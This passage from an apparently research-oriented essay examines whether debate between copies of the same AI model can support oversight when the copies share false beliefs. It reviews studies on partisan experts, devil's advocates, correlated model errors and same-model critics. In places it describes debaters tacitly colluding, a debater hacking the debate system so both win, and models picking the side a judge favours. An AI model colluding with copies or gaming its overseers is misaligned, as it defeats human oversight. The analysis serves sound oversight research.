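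A numerical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each search costs 1 and succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the other. A lone investigator, who has to decide in advance what to look for, gets a bonus whenever the verdict favours either side. Searching for one side's evidence earns the bonus 40% of the time, while searching for both sides' evidence earns it when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time ($2\times0.4\times0.6$). The second search adds only eight percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $1/0.08=12.5$ to make it worthwhile. At that minimum, the expected payment is 6.

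Two advocates each get a bonus only if their own side wins. If both search, each earns it 24% of the time ($0.4\times0.6$), and an advocate who doesn't search never earns it. A bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make each of them search. The expected total payment is 2, which equals the cost of the two searches, and the judge gets the same evidence for a third of the price.

*Partisan Advocates* extends this approach to contracts that pay for information as well as for the decision. It still finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents, especially when the partisans act as advocates.

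Not every model of searching favours opposed experts, though. *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games* (Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee, 2018) cites work by Kartik and colleagues in which a second expert, whether like-minded or opposed, may make the first one search less. The judge may then be better off with one biased expert than with two.

The advocates' advantage also depends on each of them having something to find. Suppose both use the same archive and the evidence for the defendant isn't in it. The defendant's advocate can't succeed, however large the bonus. If the judge doesn't know about the gap, the advocate's failure will look like a sign that the defendant has no case.

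Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, tested how partisans search for facts. They asked 104 first-year law students to act as attorneys in a criminal case about a man who stabbed a friend after the friend knocked him down. The only issue was whether he had acted in self-defence. The students could buy facts on five occasions, and each fact cost more than the last. They then chose which ones to pass on to the judge.

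The experimenters told half of the students to advance one party's interests, and tied part of their pay to a favourable verdict. They told the other half to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay didn't depend on the verdict. The experimenters also varied what the students believed about the opposing attorney's role, and the share of the facts they bought that favoured their side (25%, 50% or 75%).

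Lind and colleagues found that the partisans searched harder than the neutral attorneys only when most of the facts were against them. When 25% of the facts favoured their side, the partisans bought 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for the neutral attorneys. When half or three quarters were favourable, the difference was not significant.

This is encouraging for a debate between two copies that share a false belief. Most of what the copy defending the right answer can think of will probably seem to count against it, and the law students worked hardest in much the same position. But partisans on the weaker side should work harder whether or not that side is right, so the judge may think the case is closer than it is. In the most uneven condition, with partisans on both sides, the weaker side's attorney bought 27.5 facts on average and the stronger side's bought 17. If each passed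 on all the facts that favoured their own side and no others, about 35% of the facts before the judge would favour the weaker side, compared with 25% of the available facts.

The partisan attorneys came close to passing on only favourable facts. Lind and colleagues scored each presentation from 0, if it had the same mix of facts that the attorney had found, to 1, if it was as slanted as possible. Across conditions, neutral attorneys averaged 0.01 to 0.15 and partisans 0.81 to 0.97. Partisans slanted their presentations slightly less when they thought the opponent was also a partisan, which Lind and colleagues hadn't quite expected.

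We can't tell from the experiment whether the money or the role made the losing partisans search, because the students received both together. Every search also succeeded, since a student who paid for a fact always got one. The experiment therefore tested whether people will search, but not whether they would find anything if both sides were ignorant of the same things.

### When both sides know the same things

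Bhattacharya and colleagues model two experts whose knowledge may overlap. Each knows the right figure with some probability. An expert who knows it can reveal it or pretend not to know, but can't give a false figure, and one who doesn't know has to admit it. The judge can choose either a pair who want opposite things or a pair who want the same thing. Whether one expert knows the figure may be correlated with whether the other does, for example because they consult the same sources or run the same test on the same data.

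In the earlier damages case, suppose every figure from 0 to 100 is equally likely and each expert has a 50% chance of knowing the right one. The judge wants to minimize the average squared error.

Suppose first that one expert wants a low award and the other a high one. If neither reveals anything, the judge awards 50. The first expert will reveal any figure below 50 and the second any figure above it. Only one expert therefore has a reason to reveal a given figure, and that expert knows it half of the time. What the other expert knows makes no difference, so correlation between what the two know has no effect.

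Now suppose that both want a low award. The judge will be suspicious if they are silent, and will award more than 50. Both experts will reveal any figure below that award and neither will reveal a higher one. If $u$ is the probability that neither of them knows the figure, the formulas in Bhattacharya and colleagues give

$$\text{award after silence}=\frac{100}{1+\sqrt{u}},\qquad \text{typical error}=\frac{100}{\sqrt{3}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{u}}{1+\sqrt{u}},$$

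where the typical error is the square root of the average squared error. If the experts' knowledge is independent, $u$ is 0.25. If they always know the same things, it is 0.5.

| What the experts want | What they know | Award after silence | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite awards | Any degree of overlap | 50 | 20.4 |
| Both a low award | Independent | 66.7 | 19.2 |
| Both a low award | Both know or neither does | 58.6 | 23.9 |

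When the experts' knowledge is independent, the judge does slightly better with two who want the same thing, because each can supply a figure the other doesn't know. As their knowledge overlaps more, the second expert adds less. In this example, an opposed pair is better once the correlation between the experts' knowledge exceeds about 0.2. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that there is always such a threshold, but it depends on how the possible figures are distributed and how harmful large errors are. If large errors are harmful enough, the opposed pair can be better even when the experts' knowledge is independent.

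Debaters trained alike probably share much of their knowledge, so this result supports paying them to disagree. But Bhattacharya and colleagues point out that consulting the opposed pair is like consulting one unbiased expert who knows the figure half the time. If two copies of a model are in this position, the judge learns no more from their debate than from one honest copy.

Different knowledge can help the judge much more than opposed interests. If, in every case, exactly one of the two experts knows the figure, $u$ is 0. The judge can then award 100 if both stay silent. Neither expert wants that, so whichever one knows the figure will reveal it. The judge is right every time, even though both experts want the same thing. With an opposed pair, the typical error would still be 20.4. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, describe a similar trade-off for a leader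 choosing between an adviser with similar views, whose information may overlap with the leader's own, and a more biased one with independent information.

The model leaves out the effort of searching, and including it would favour opposed experts. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that when information takes effort to find, experts with the same interest may each leave the work to the other. Opposed experts don't have this problem, because they report different figures.

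A more serious omission for shared bias is confident error, since the experts in the main model may be ignorant but are never wrong. Bhattacharya and colleagues tried a simpler version in which an expert sometimes observes the wrong answer, and found that small amounts of error didn't change which pair was better. But the experts in that version err independently. If both are instead sure the figure is 30 when it is really 70, the expert who wants a low award will report 30 and the other will have no different figure to offer. The judge will be wrong by 40. If both had admitted they didn't know, the judge would have awarded 50 and been wrong by only 20.

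### When opponents go easy on each other

These arguments all assume that the two sides actually compete. In a strictly zero-sum contest, they have nothing to bargain over. Irving and colleagues add that playing many debates doesn't change the best strategy. A debater can't gain by sparing an opponent in one debate in return for a favour in a later one, because the total reward is still fixed.

But because the total is fixed, a model that plays Alice half the time and Bob the other half will average 0.5 whether both copies attack or neither does. If the effort of attacking lowers each copy's payoff by 0.05, both average 0.45 when they attack and 0.5 when they don't. Either copy would still gain by attacking alone whenever it expected to win more than 0.05 in votes, so a designer who rewards each role separately can usually expect attacks. But a model that expected its copy to make the same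 choice might prefer not to attack in either role. Copies are well placed to coordinate like this because each can predict the other without communicating.

Debaters may also care about something besides the verdict. Two opposing forensic experts, for example, may depend on the same technique. If one would gain 0.4 by exposing a weakness in it but lose 0.5 in future work, that expert keeps quiet, even though the contest itself is zero-sum. Two AI debaters could be in the same position if both had been trained to want some outcome that the truth would threaten. Irving and colleagues describe an extreme case in which Alice hacks the system that runs the debate so that both debaters win forever, and Bob no longer needs to report her to win.

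Opponents can also stop attacking each other without agreeing to. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle in training where both debaters learn to be honest and, with no lies left to expose, forget how to expose them. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Designers can sometimes prevent this by making the model debate earlier versions of itself, though Irving and colleagues say this isn't guaranteed to work. The earlier versions may be better at attacking lies, but they will probably share many of the model's false beliefs.

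## Arguing for a side that neither debater believes

When two copies of a model share a false belief, a reward can make one of them argue for the truth, but that copy will be less convinced of its side than its opponent is.

A simple model shows why that is the hardest case for oversight debate. Suppose that defending the truth makes a debater more persuasive by $t$ points and defending its own belief makes it more persuasive by $b$ points, on the Elo scale that chess federations use to rate players. A debater with a lead of $x$ points wins with probability

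$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-x/400}}.$$

When both copies believe the truth, the one defending it leads by $t+b$. When both believe a falsehood, the one defending the truth leads by only $t-b$, and will usually lose if $b$ is larger than $t$. With $t=100$ and $b=150$, for example, the truth wins 81% of debates on questions the copies would have answered correctly and 43% on the others. If they would have answered 85% of all questions correctly, the truth wins 75% of debates overall, whereas the designer could have got 85% right by just asking one copy. The designer needs the debate for the other 15% of questions, but on those it picks the truth less often than a coin toss would.

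Only experiments can settle how much conviction is worth compared with being right. The oldest ones used people.

### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

Mill wanted people to hear objections from those who believe them. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether this matters by keeping the words the same and changing only why the speaker said them. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives her account of two experiments.

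In the first, four people sat at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal-injury case. They could choose among eight ranges, from $75,000 or less to more than $525,000, and all of them began by favouring less than $150,000. Each person received scripted messages in which two of the others agreed with them. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used identical arguments.

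Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the opinion they already held.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then asked whether a devil's advocate would do better if people knew she meant what she said. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and one member of each group was an accomplice typing from a script. She played either a sincere dissenter or a devil's advocate. When she played a devil's advocate, the group knew that she believed what she was arguing, knew that she believed the opposite, or didn't know her opinion. The participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could.

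People proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, when they heard a sincere dissenter than when they heard any of the three devil's advocates, whose effects didn't differ significantly from one another. Even an advocate known to be sincere lost the advantage once the experimenter had asked her to play the part. Nemeth suggests that people treat a role-player differently because they can't persuade her to change position.

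This result is less worrying for oversight debate than it first seems. When an organiser assigns both sides, both debaters are playing a role, so a judge who discounts role-players has no reason to discount the true answer more than the false one. AI judges also may not know what the debaters believe. Liu and colleagues, for example, told their AI judges that one side was arguing for the true answer but didn't mention either debater's opinion.

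Because the scripts were fixed, the experiments also show only how listeners respond to a given argument. An advocate who doesn't believe a position might never have thought of that argument. Nemeth and colleagues also didn't measure whether anyone reached a right answer, and people who propose more solutions don't necessarily choose a better one.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) came closer to the problem of shared bias by studying how groups look for information once they favour an option. People tend to seek information that supports the option they favour. The 201 participants, employees and managers from businesses and public organisations, worked in groups of three. In some groups all three members had favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one disagreed with the other two. Some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate.

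Real disagreement prevented one-sided searching more effectively than a devil's advocate did. A group that agrees and appoints a devil's advocate is much like two copies that share a belief, which suggests that assigned opposition would help the copies less than real disagreement would. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues identify confidence as an important part of the explanation. Presumably, people become less sure of their choice when a colleague really disagrees, and so stay interested in evidence against it. A colleague who is known to agree and is only playing a role gives them less reason to doubt their choice.

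However, these experiments mostly compare assigned opposition with sincere opposition, which two copies with the same false belief can't provide. Their alternative is no opposition, and assigned opposition does better than that. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite a 1990 review by Schwenk, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who weren't. The law students who searched hardest when most of the facts were against them had also been assigned their side.

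Sincere dissenters may also bring information as well as conviction. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, gave 135 groups of three a personnel decision with four options and divided the information so that no member could identify the best option from their own share. They describe dissent as helping groups decide well in this situation. When people have different information, a disagreement is a sign that somebody knows something the others don't. Two copies reading the same text have no different information to exchange, so even a sincere disagreement between them might help less than one between people.

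### Debaters that drift back to their own opinion

An AI debater has to write its own arguments, and it may stop defending the side it was given. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) observed this when language models played American partisans. They created 40 Republican and 40 Democrat characters, each with a life story and opinions on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A Republican and a Democrat debated each topic with a third character, whose only instruction was "You are an American". The researchers used the third character's opinions as a proxy for the model's own.

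Every character privately rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10 before the debate and after each round. Taubenfeld and colleagues averaged the ratings over 40 debates on each topic. The third character's rating barely changed, while the partisans' ratings moved towards it, mostly in the first round. The third character leaned towards the Democrats on every topic except illegal immigration, so the Republicans' ratings moved the most.

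The partisans drifted in the same direction when the third character was absent. Two Republicans talking to each other also became more moderate, although people who agree tend to become more extreme when they talk. It therefore seems unlikely that the partisans were simply giving in to an opponent's arguments.

To test whether the model's own leaning caused the drift, Taubenfeld and colleagues changed that leaning. They had one model, Mistral 7B, answer 100 questions as a Republican, 20 times each, and trained it further on those 2,000 answers. When they repeated the debates, the characters' opinions moved in the Republican direction along with the model's. The character descriptions and instructions were the same as before, so this is good evidence of a causal link.

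*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with five other models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1. The debates ran for ten rounds, plus opening and closing statements. A separate model rated each statement, because a character rating itself may reproduce the bias under study. Republican characters again moved towards the Democrats, who stayed roughly where they had started. But on some topics two characters from the same party became more extreme together, so characters don't always drift towards the model's own leaning.

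Bandaru and colleagues also found that sharing a model didn't make characters side with each other. A neutral character running on the Republican's model was no closer to the Republican's view than one running on the Democrat's model. Apparently the characters shared a set of opinions but didn't favor copies of themselves.

On most topics, Republican characters also moved sharply towards the Democrats when they gave an announced closing statement, but much less when the debate stopped without one. Bandaru and colleagues suggest that models fall back on what they learned in training when they have to commit themselves. But the characters were asked to mention any change of opinion in their closing statements, which may explain some of the movement. A similar retreat in an oversight debate would be harmful, because the closing statement is the last thing the judge reads.

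None of these characters gained anything by winning, and they were free to change their minds. The organiser of an oversight debate can forbid debaters from conceding, which should at least ensure that the judge hears two different answers. But a debater can obey that rule and still leave out the best argument for its side.

### How much conviction helps an AI debater

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, María Victoria Carro and her colleagues kept the debaters on their assigned sides and measured how well they did. To find out what the models believed before any debate, they collected 300 questions without agreed answers. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue with a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction, and 50 were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

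The researchers asked four models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and treated a model's most frequent answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145. The models' answers also varied very little when the researchers repeated a question in the same words. All four averaged around 0.01 or 0.02 on a measure of variation that runs from 0 to about 1.10.

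Consistency is only a rough sign of belief, and Carro's team call their method relatively weak. A model might give the same answer every time because it learned what people like to hear. This may not matter much here, since whether models share a false belief depends only on the answers they give.

Each of the four models debated every other on all 145 questions, arguing both sides. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words and wasn't allowed to concede. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided who won. All four had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed than when they argued against it. The same was true in consultancy, where they had no opponent.

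*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* presents this as evidence that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But "lying" here means arguing against one's own belief, so when the debaters share a false belief, the one defending it has the advantage. The experiment therefore suggests that $b$ is greater than zero but gives no evidence about $t$, because the questions had no right answers.

It also isn't clear that conviction caused the advantage. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, regardless of who was defending it. Carro's team infer that the judge's own beliefs mattered a great deal. If the judge and the debaters agreed on most dilemmas, debaters would win more often when defending their own opinions, even if conviction didn't improve their arguments. To rule this out, an experimenter would need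 debaters who believed different things, or a judge with no opinion.

Ratings of the arguments support the same conclusion. Carro's team gave another model, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments that one debater had written for opposite sides of the same question, without telling it which side the debater believed. GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments that went against the debater's belief, judging them clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. These arguments also tended to attack the opponent more.

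A debater doesn't necessarily argue weakly for a side it doesn't believe. Carro's team suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, though they doubt how far the comparison holds. The judge may also have given more weight to its own opinion than to the quality of the arguments. If so, a copy defending a truth the judge doesn't believe might make the better case and still lose.

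Letting debaters choose their sides wouldn't reliably produce sincere opposition. In another part of the study, the researchers described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model, such as a vindictive person who approves of vigilante justice. The models then often chose the side the judge would favour. Without the description, they rarely argued against their own opinion. When debaters know that the judge holds a popular false belief, both may choose to defend it, even if one of them knows it is false.

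### When a copy has to oppose the model's own answer

To test whether an unconvinced copy can help a judge reach the truth, researchers need questions with right answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used 128 questions from each of nine such sets. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. These models are old by now, but the experiment included cases where a debater had to argue for an answer that neither copy believed.

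For each question, Kenton and colleagues recorded which of two answers Gemini Pro 1.5 chose when asked directly. In open debate, one copy of the model defended that answer and another had to oppose it. In open consultancy, the first copy had no opponent. The model's choice was correct for 88% of the questions about an article that the judge couldn't see, 84% of the questions without an article and 71% of the questions with images. When the choice was wrong, the opposing copy in a debate had to defend the correct answer against the one the model had chosen.

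In consultancy, the judge accepted the model's wrong choices about as readily as its right ones. In debate, the judge accepted wrong choices much less often and right choices slightly less often. If the opposing copy had only made the judge more doubtful in general, the judge should have rejected right and wrong choices at more similar rates. So the copy, or the judge's own knowledge once both answers had a defender, helped the judge tell right choices from wrong ones.

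This benefit came with lower accuracy when the model chose the right answer. A model that is right 84% of the time makes 5.25 right choices for every wrong one, so losing 4 percentage points of accuracy on the right choices cancels a gain of 21 points on the wrong ones. On the questions about articles, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other two groups of questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both formats, and the weaker judges were less accurate in debate.

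Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants as many correct answers as possible may prefer consultancy. Kenton and colleagues argue that noticing when the stronger model is wrong is probably more important for training, since rewarding its mistakes would reinforce them.

The experiment also provides a little evidence that debaters are more persuasive when they believe what they argue. The consultant fooled the judge more often when defending a wrong answer the model had chosen itself than when defending a wrong answer assigned regardless of what the model would have chosen. But Kenton and colleagues suspect that the questions the model answers wrongly are harder, which would also make the judge easier to fool.

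The same uncertainty affects their finding that debaters were more persuasive when assigned the right answer. If a model believes the right answer to a share $c$ of the questions, the simple model above gives the defender of the truth an average lead of

$$c(t+b)+(1-c)(t-b)=t+(2c-1)b.$$

With $c=0.84$, the lead is $t+0.68b$. Debaters could therefore seem to benefit from defending the truth even if $t$ were zero, only because they usually believed it. To isolate $t$, an experimenter would have to compare debates on questions the model gets right with debates on questions it gets wrong.

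Kenton and colleagues note that developers had trained their debaters to be honest, which may have handicapped the one defending the wrong answer. If both debaters shared a false belief, any such handicap would fall on the one defending the truth, because it would be arguing for a claim it believed was false.

Cutting the assigned debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to the judge's accuracy. In a single round, both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could respond to the other's argument. This suggests that much of the opponent's contribution was to present another answer, and that rebuttal seemed to add little. For the car-wash question, this would mean that a copy could help by explaining why one should drive, without first seeing the case for walking.

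When the judge had the same information as the debaters, however, debate was at best slightly better than letting the judge answer alone. In those cases, the second copy may mostly have kept the judge from deferring to the first. Debate helped more clearly when only the debaters had read the article, because they could quote passages and a tool confirmed that the quotations were real.

Kenton and colleagues also examined 24 debates, drawn from two sets of questions, that the strongest judge had decided wrongly. Only three of the mistakes happened because the debater on the right side argued poorly. Fourteen happened because the judge reasoned badly or didn't pay attention, six because the question was ambiguous, and one was impossible to avoid without outside information. In the logic problems that made up half the sample, the losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly. But Kenton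 and colleagues didn't separate out the questions on which the model itself preferred the wrong answer, where a copy of the model would be most likely to miss the flaw.

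## Whether a like-trained opponent can find the flaw

A copy of the debater may miss a flaw that it would find on another try, in which case more time or a second copy will help. But if no model trained in the same way can find the flaw, neither will help.

Suppose 30% of the flaws in a model's answers are invisible to every member of its family, and a member that looks for any other flaw finds it 90% of the time. One opponent from the family finds 63% of all flaws ($0.7\times0.9$). Three copies that search separately find about 70%:

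$$0.7\times(1-0.1^3)\approx0.70.$$

Three opponents that also find 63% each, but whose misses are fully independent, find about 95%:

$$1-0.37^3\approx0.95.$$

The second copy adds about six percentage points and the third less than one. No number of copies can find more than 70%.

As a designer adds more copies, they will stop finding new flaws, but this is weak evidence that few are left, because the copies can all miss the same ones, as Mill's critics can. If half of all answers contain a flaw and no opponent ever reports a false one, an answer has a 23% chance of being flawed after three copies find nothing, compared with 5% after three independent opponents find nothing.

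Real flaws are rarely completely invisible, since a longer search or a better tool may expose some of them. The 30% is best read as the share of flaws that a copy can't find under the conditions of a particular debate.

### How often models make the same mistakes

It is hard to measure the share of invisible flaws, because somebody has to find them first. Researchers have instead measured how closely different models' errors are correlated. A formula from survey statistics shows what this correlation does to the value of extra voters. The average of $n$ errors with average correlation $r$ varies $1+(n-1)r$ times as much as it would if they were independent, so the voters are worth only

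$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

independent ones. If $r$ is 0, all $n$ count. If $r$ is 1, they count as one voter, and for anything in between $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$. In the example above, the copies' misses have a correlation of about 0.73. Three copies are therefore worth about 1.2 independent searchers, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.4.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth 2.18 independent votes. Their majority was right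 72.0% of the time, barely above the best single model's 71.8%. Allowing for some pairs being harder than others, Kohli estimates that the majority of nine independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

Many of the sentence pairs were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may have been reasonable readings that most annotators didn't share. But ambiguity doesn't seem to explain most of the correlation. On pairs where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. On a different task with fixed right answers, they were equivalent to 1.99.

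Choosing models from different companies reduced the correlation between their errors surprisingly little. Kohli found that the average error correlation was only 0.047 higher for two models from the same family than for two from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

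Models also seem to make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* finds this pattern using a new measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). Raw agreement is a poor measure of how similar errors are, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. CAPA adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its final choice.

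*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the same trend with a simpler measure. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when the models had the same developer, and more than 5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy.

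The trend has continued in more recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, using 400 pairs with known preferences. The models were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open-weight (downloadable) models averaged 63% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.18 on the same pairs.

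Such figures are hard to interpret when models are very accurate, because mistakes in the answer key make up a larger share of their apparent errors. Suppose 5% of the reference answers were wrong, and three judges erred independently on about 3% of the pairs. Each would appear to be 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.56, because all three would usually be marked wrong on the same mislabeled pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random barely changed their estimate for the ten open-weight judges, but those judges make so many errors that a few bad labels have little effect. There is no particular reason to think that 5% of the answers were wrong, but some of the apparent convergence among the best models may come from errors in the answer key.

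Hossain and colleagues also show that a more independent panel of judges isn't always more accurate. Adding the five open-weight models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.88 to 3.83, because the weaker models made different mistakes. But they also made many more mistakes, and the majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

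A debate also differs from a vote because one debater who finds the flaw may be enough. In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the sentence pairs, while the majority was wrong on 28%. So on roughly 23% of the pairs, at least one model had the right answer but was outvoted. A good argument from that model might have changed the result. But with three possible labels, at least one of nine random guessers would pick the right one 97% of the time, so the outvoted model may have been right by chance and had no good argument.

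### Mistakes that a model can make and also catch

In all of these studies the models answered questions on their own, so none shows whether a model that makes a mistake could recognise the same mistake when somebody else makes it. A model that says you should walk to the car wash might approve another model's advice to walk, or it might notice that the car has to come too.

People can sometimes find flaws in the arguments of someone who reasons as they do. In 2016 the psychologist Emmanuel Trouche and his colleagues showed people their own earlier arguments as if someone else had made them. Many of those who didn't recognize the arguments as their own rejected them.

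In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) ran a comparable test on 14 open-weight language models that weren't trained to reason at length before answering. In one condition, Tsui started the model's own reply with an error, such as "The answer is 3" for 1 + 1, and let the model continue. In the other, the same words appeared in the user's message. The errors ranged from simple ones like this to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions.

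If $a_{\text{own}}$ is how often the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own reply, and $a_{\text{user}}$ is how often it does so when the error is in the user's message, Tsui measures the difference as

$$1-\frac{a_{\text{own}}}{a_{\text{user}}}.$$

On average, the 14 models were 64.5% less likely to recover from errors in their own replies than from errors in the user's message. A model that recovered from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of those in its own reply would have a gap of 65%. Tsui calls this gap a blind spot. The models could find the errors but mostly failed to look for them in their own text, so it isn't a shared blind spot in the sense used here. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the gap by 89.3% on average.

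Tsui traces the problem to training data. A typical example in ordinary instruction-training data contains no words that signal a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however", while one in data from reasoning models contains dozens. Further training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the gap by 76%. Newer models that have learned to check themselves as they reason probably have less of this problem.

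For oversight debate, this is a reason to present the answer to the critic as someone else's work instead of asking the model to continue its own reply with a criticism. Most current designs already do this, and it takes almost no extra effort.

However, Tsui had planted most of these errors, and a model is unlikely to have a false belief such as 1 + 1 = 3. Errors a model makes by itself are more like a shared false belief. When Tsui put models' own natural errors in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They had caught none of these errors in their own replies, so changing the speaker helped, but only a little. Tsui notes that the models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

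A critic in a debate should do better than this. Tsui's models received a question with a wrong answer attached, and nobody told them to look for faults or rewarded them for finding any. *VeriHarness* (2026) lists several other advantages that a critic can have over the model that wrote the answer, even with the same weights:

- It can concentrate on testing one claim instead of producing a whole solution.
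- It may see several attempts that disagree, which shows it where to look.
- It can look up a source or redo a calculation to settle a specific point.
- It can follow checks written by people, including checks for requirements that every attempt missed.

The first two help a critic use what it already knows. Comparing attempts won't reveal an error they all contain, so *VeriHarness* uses one verifier for disputed claims and another to challenge the claims all the attempts share. The last two can go further, because a source or a human checklist may supply something no copy of the model would have thought of.

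Having the same model review its work in a new session, however, may not be enough. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The same model then reviewed each piece, both in the original conversation and in a new session that contained only the finished work. Song scored the reviews on how many planted errors they found and how few other complaints they made. The new session scored 28.6% and the original conversation 27.1%, a difference too small to be significant. Asking for a second review in the original conversation lowered the score to 21.7%.

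### A copy as critic in a debate

The experiments by Elasky and colleagues give the best evidence that a model can be a useful opponent to a copy of itself. One copy proposed a solution to a programming task or logic puzzle, and another copy, acting as critic, could dispute the solution or agree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The judge could see the whole task, so the critic couldn't help just by revealing hidden evidence.

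The copies could find some of each other's errors. Working alone, the stronger models solved 60–74% of the tasks, but they correctly judged whether a given solution was right 76–91% of the time. Approving every solution would have scored about the same as their solving rate, so any accuracy above that comes from rejecting wrong solutions. For example, a model that solves 60% of the tasks and classifies 76% of its solutions correctly must catch at least 40% of its wrong solutions.

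In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a critic catching such a flaw. The task was to build a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$, or report that this was impossible. The proposer's program ruled out cases where $s$ was less than $n$, but the smallest possible total is $2n-1$, which occurs when all the other nodes hang directly from the root. The critic pointed this out and gave a case in which the program would fail. With three nodes, the total can't be less than 5, but the program would try to build a tree with a total of 3. Without the critic, the judge had accepted the program after checking the sample cases, but it rejected the program after working through the critic's bound and example.

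The proposer was the same model, so it could presumably have worked out the bound too. The model made the error while trying to solve the problem but could find it when it examined the solution, so the error wasn't a shared blind spot.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judge using macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones. In three of the five model pairs they tested, adding the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 percentage points over open consultancy, although one of these gains fell to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The gains came largely from better recognition of wrong solutions. In the other two pairs, the critic made no significant difference.

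Debate helped in the three pairs where the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could by reading the solution alone. In the other two, the critic was about as good at checking as the judge, so it had little to add. The critic was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, so that alone wasn't enough to make debate help.

The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the three pairs where debate helped, judges did some checking of their own in 91–100% of the correct full-debate verdicts that the researchers examined. In the other two, they did so in 31% and 53%, less often than without a critic. In one of these cases, the critic correctly said that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge replied that the program handled zero separately, which it didn't, and accepted the solution.

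A copy that shares some of the proposer's errors can therefore still be useful, as long as it recognises enough of them to be more accurate than the judge. But the errors it misses limit how much it can help. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's. Most of the critic's mistakes were approvals of wrong solutions, which left the judge with two copies of a stronger model in agreement. One would expect such mistakes if the two copies shared some errors.

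Requiring the critic to disagree would prevent such endorsements, but the critic would then have to object to correct solutions too, so its objections would be less informative.

With only five pairs, other differences between the models could explain the pattern, such as capability, since the models that benefited were generally more capable. The experiment also doesn't show how much better a critic from another family would have done, because every critic was a copy of the proposer.

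### Critics from the same family and from others

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of critic outside debate. They studied 37 open-weight models, many of which both solved problems and checked solutions. A model could check its own solutions, those of other models in its family, or those of models from a different family.

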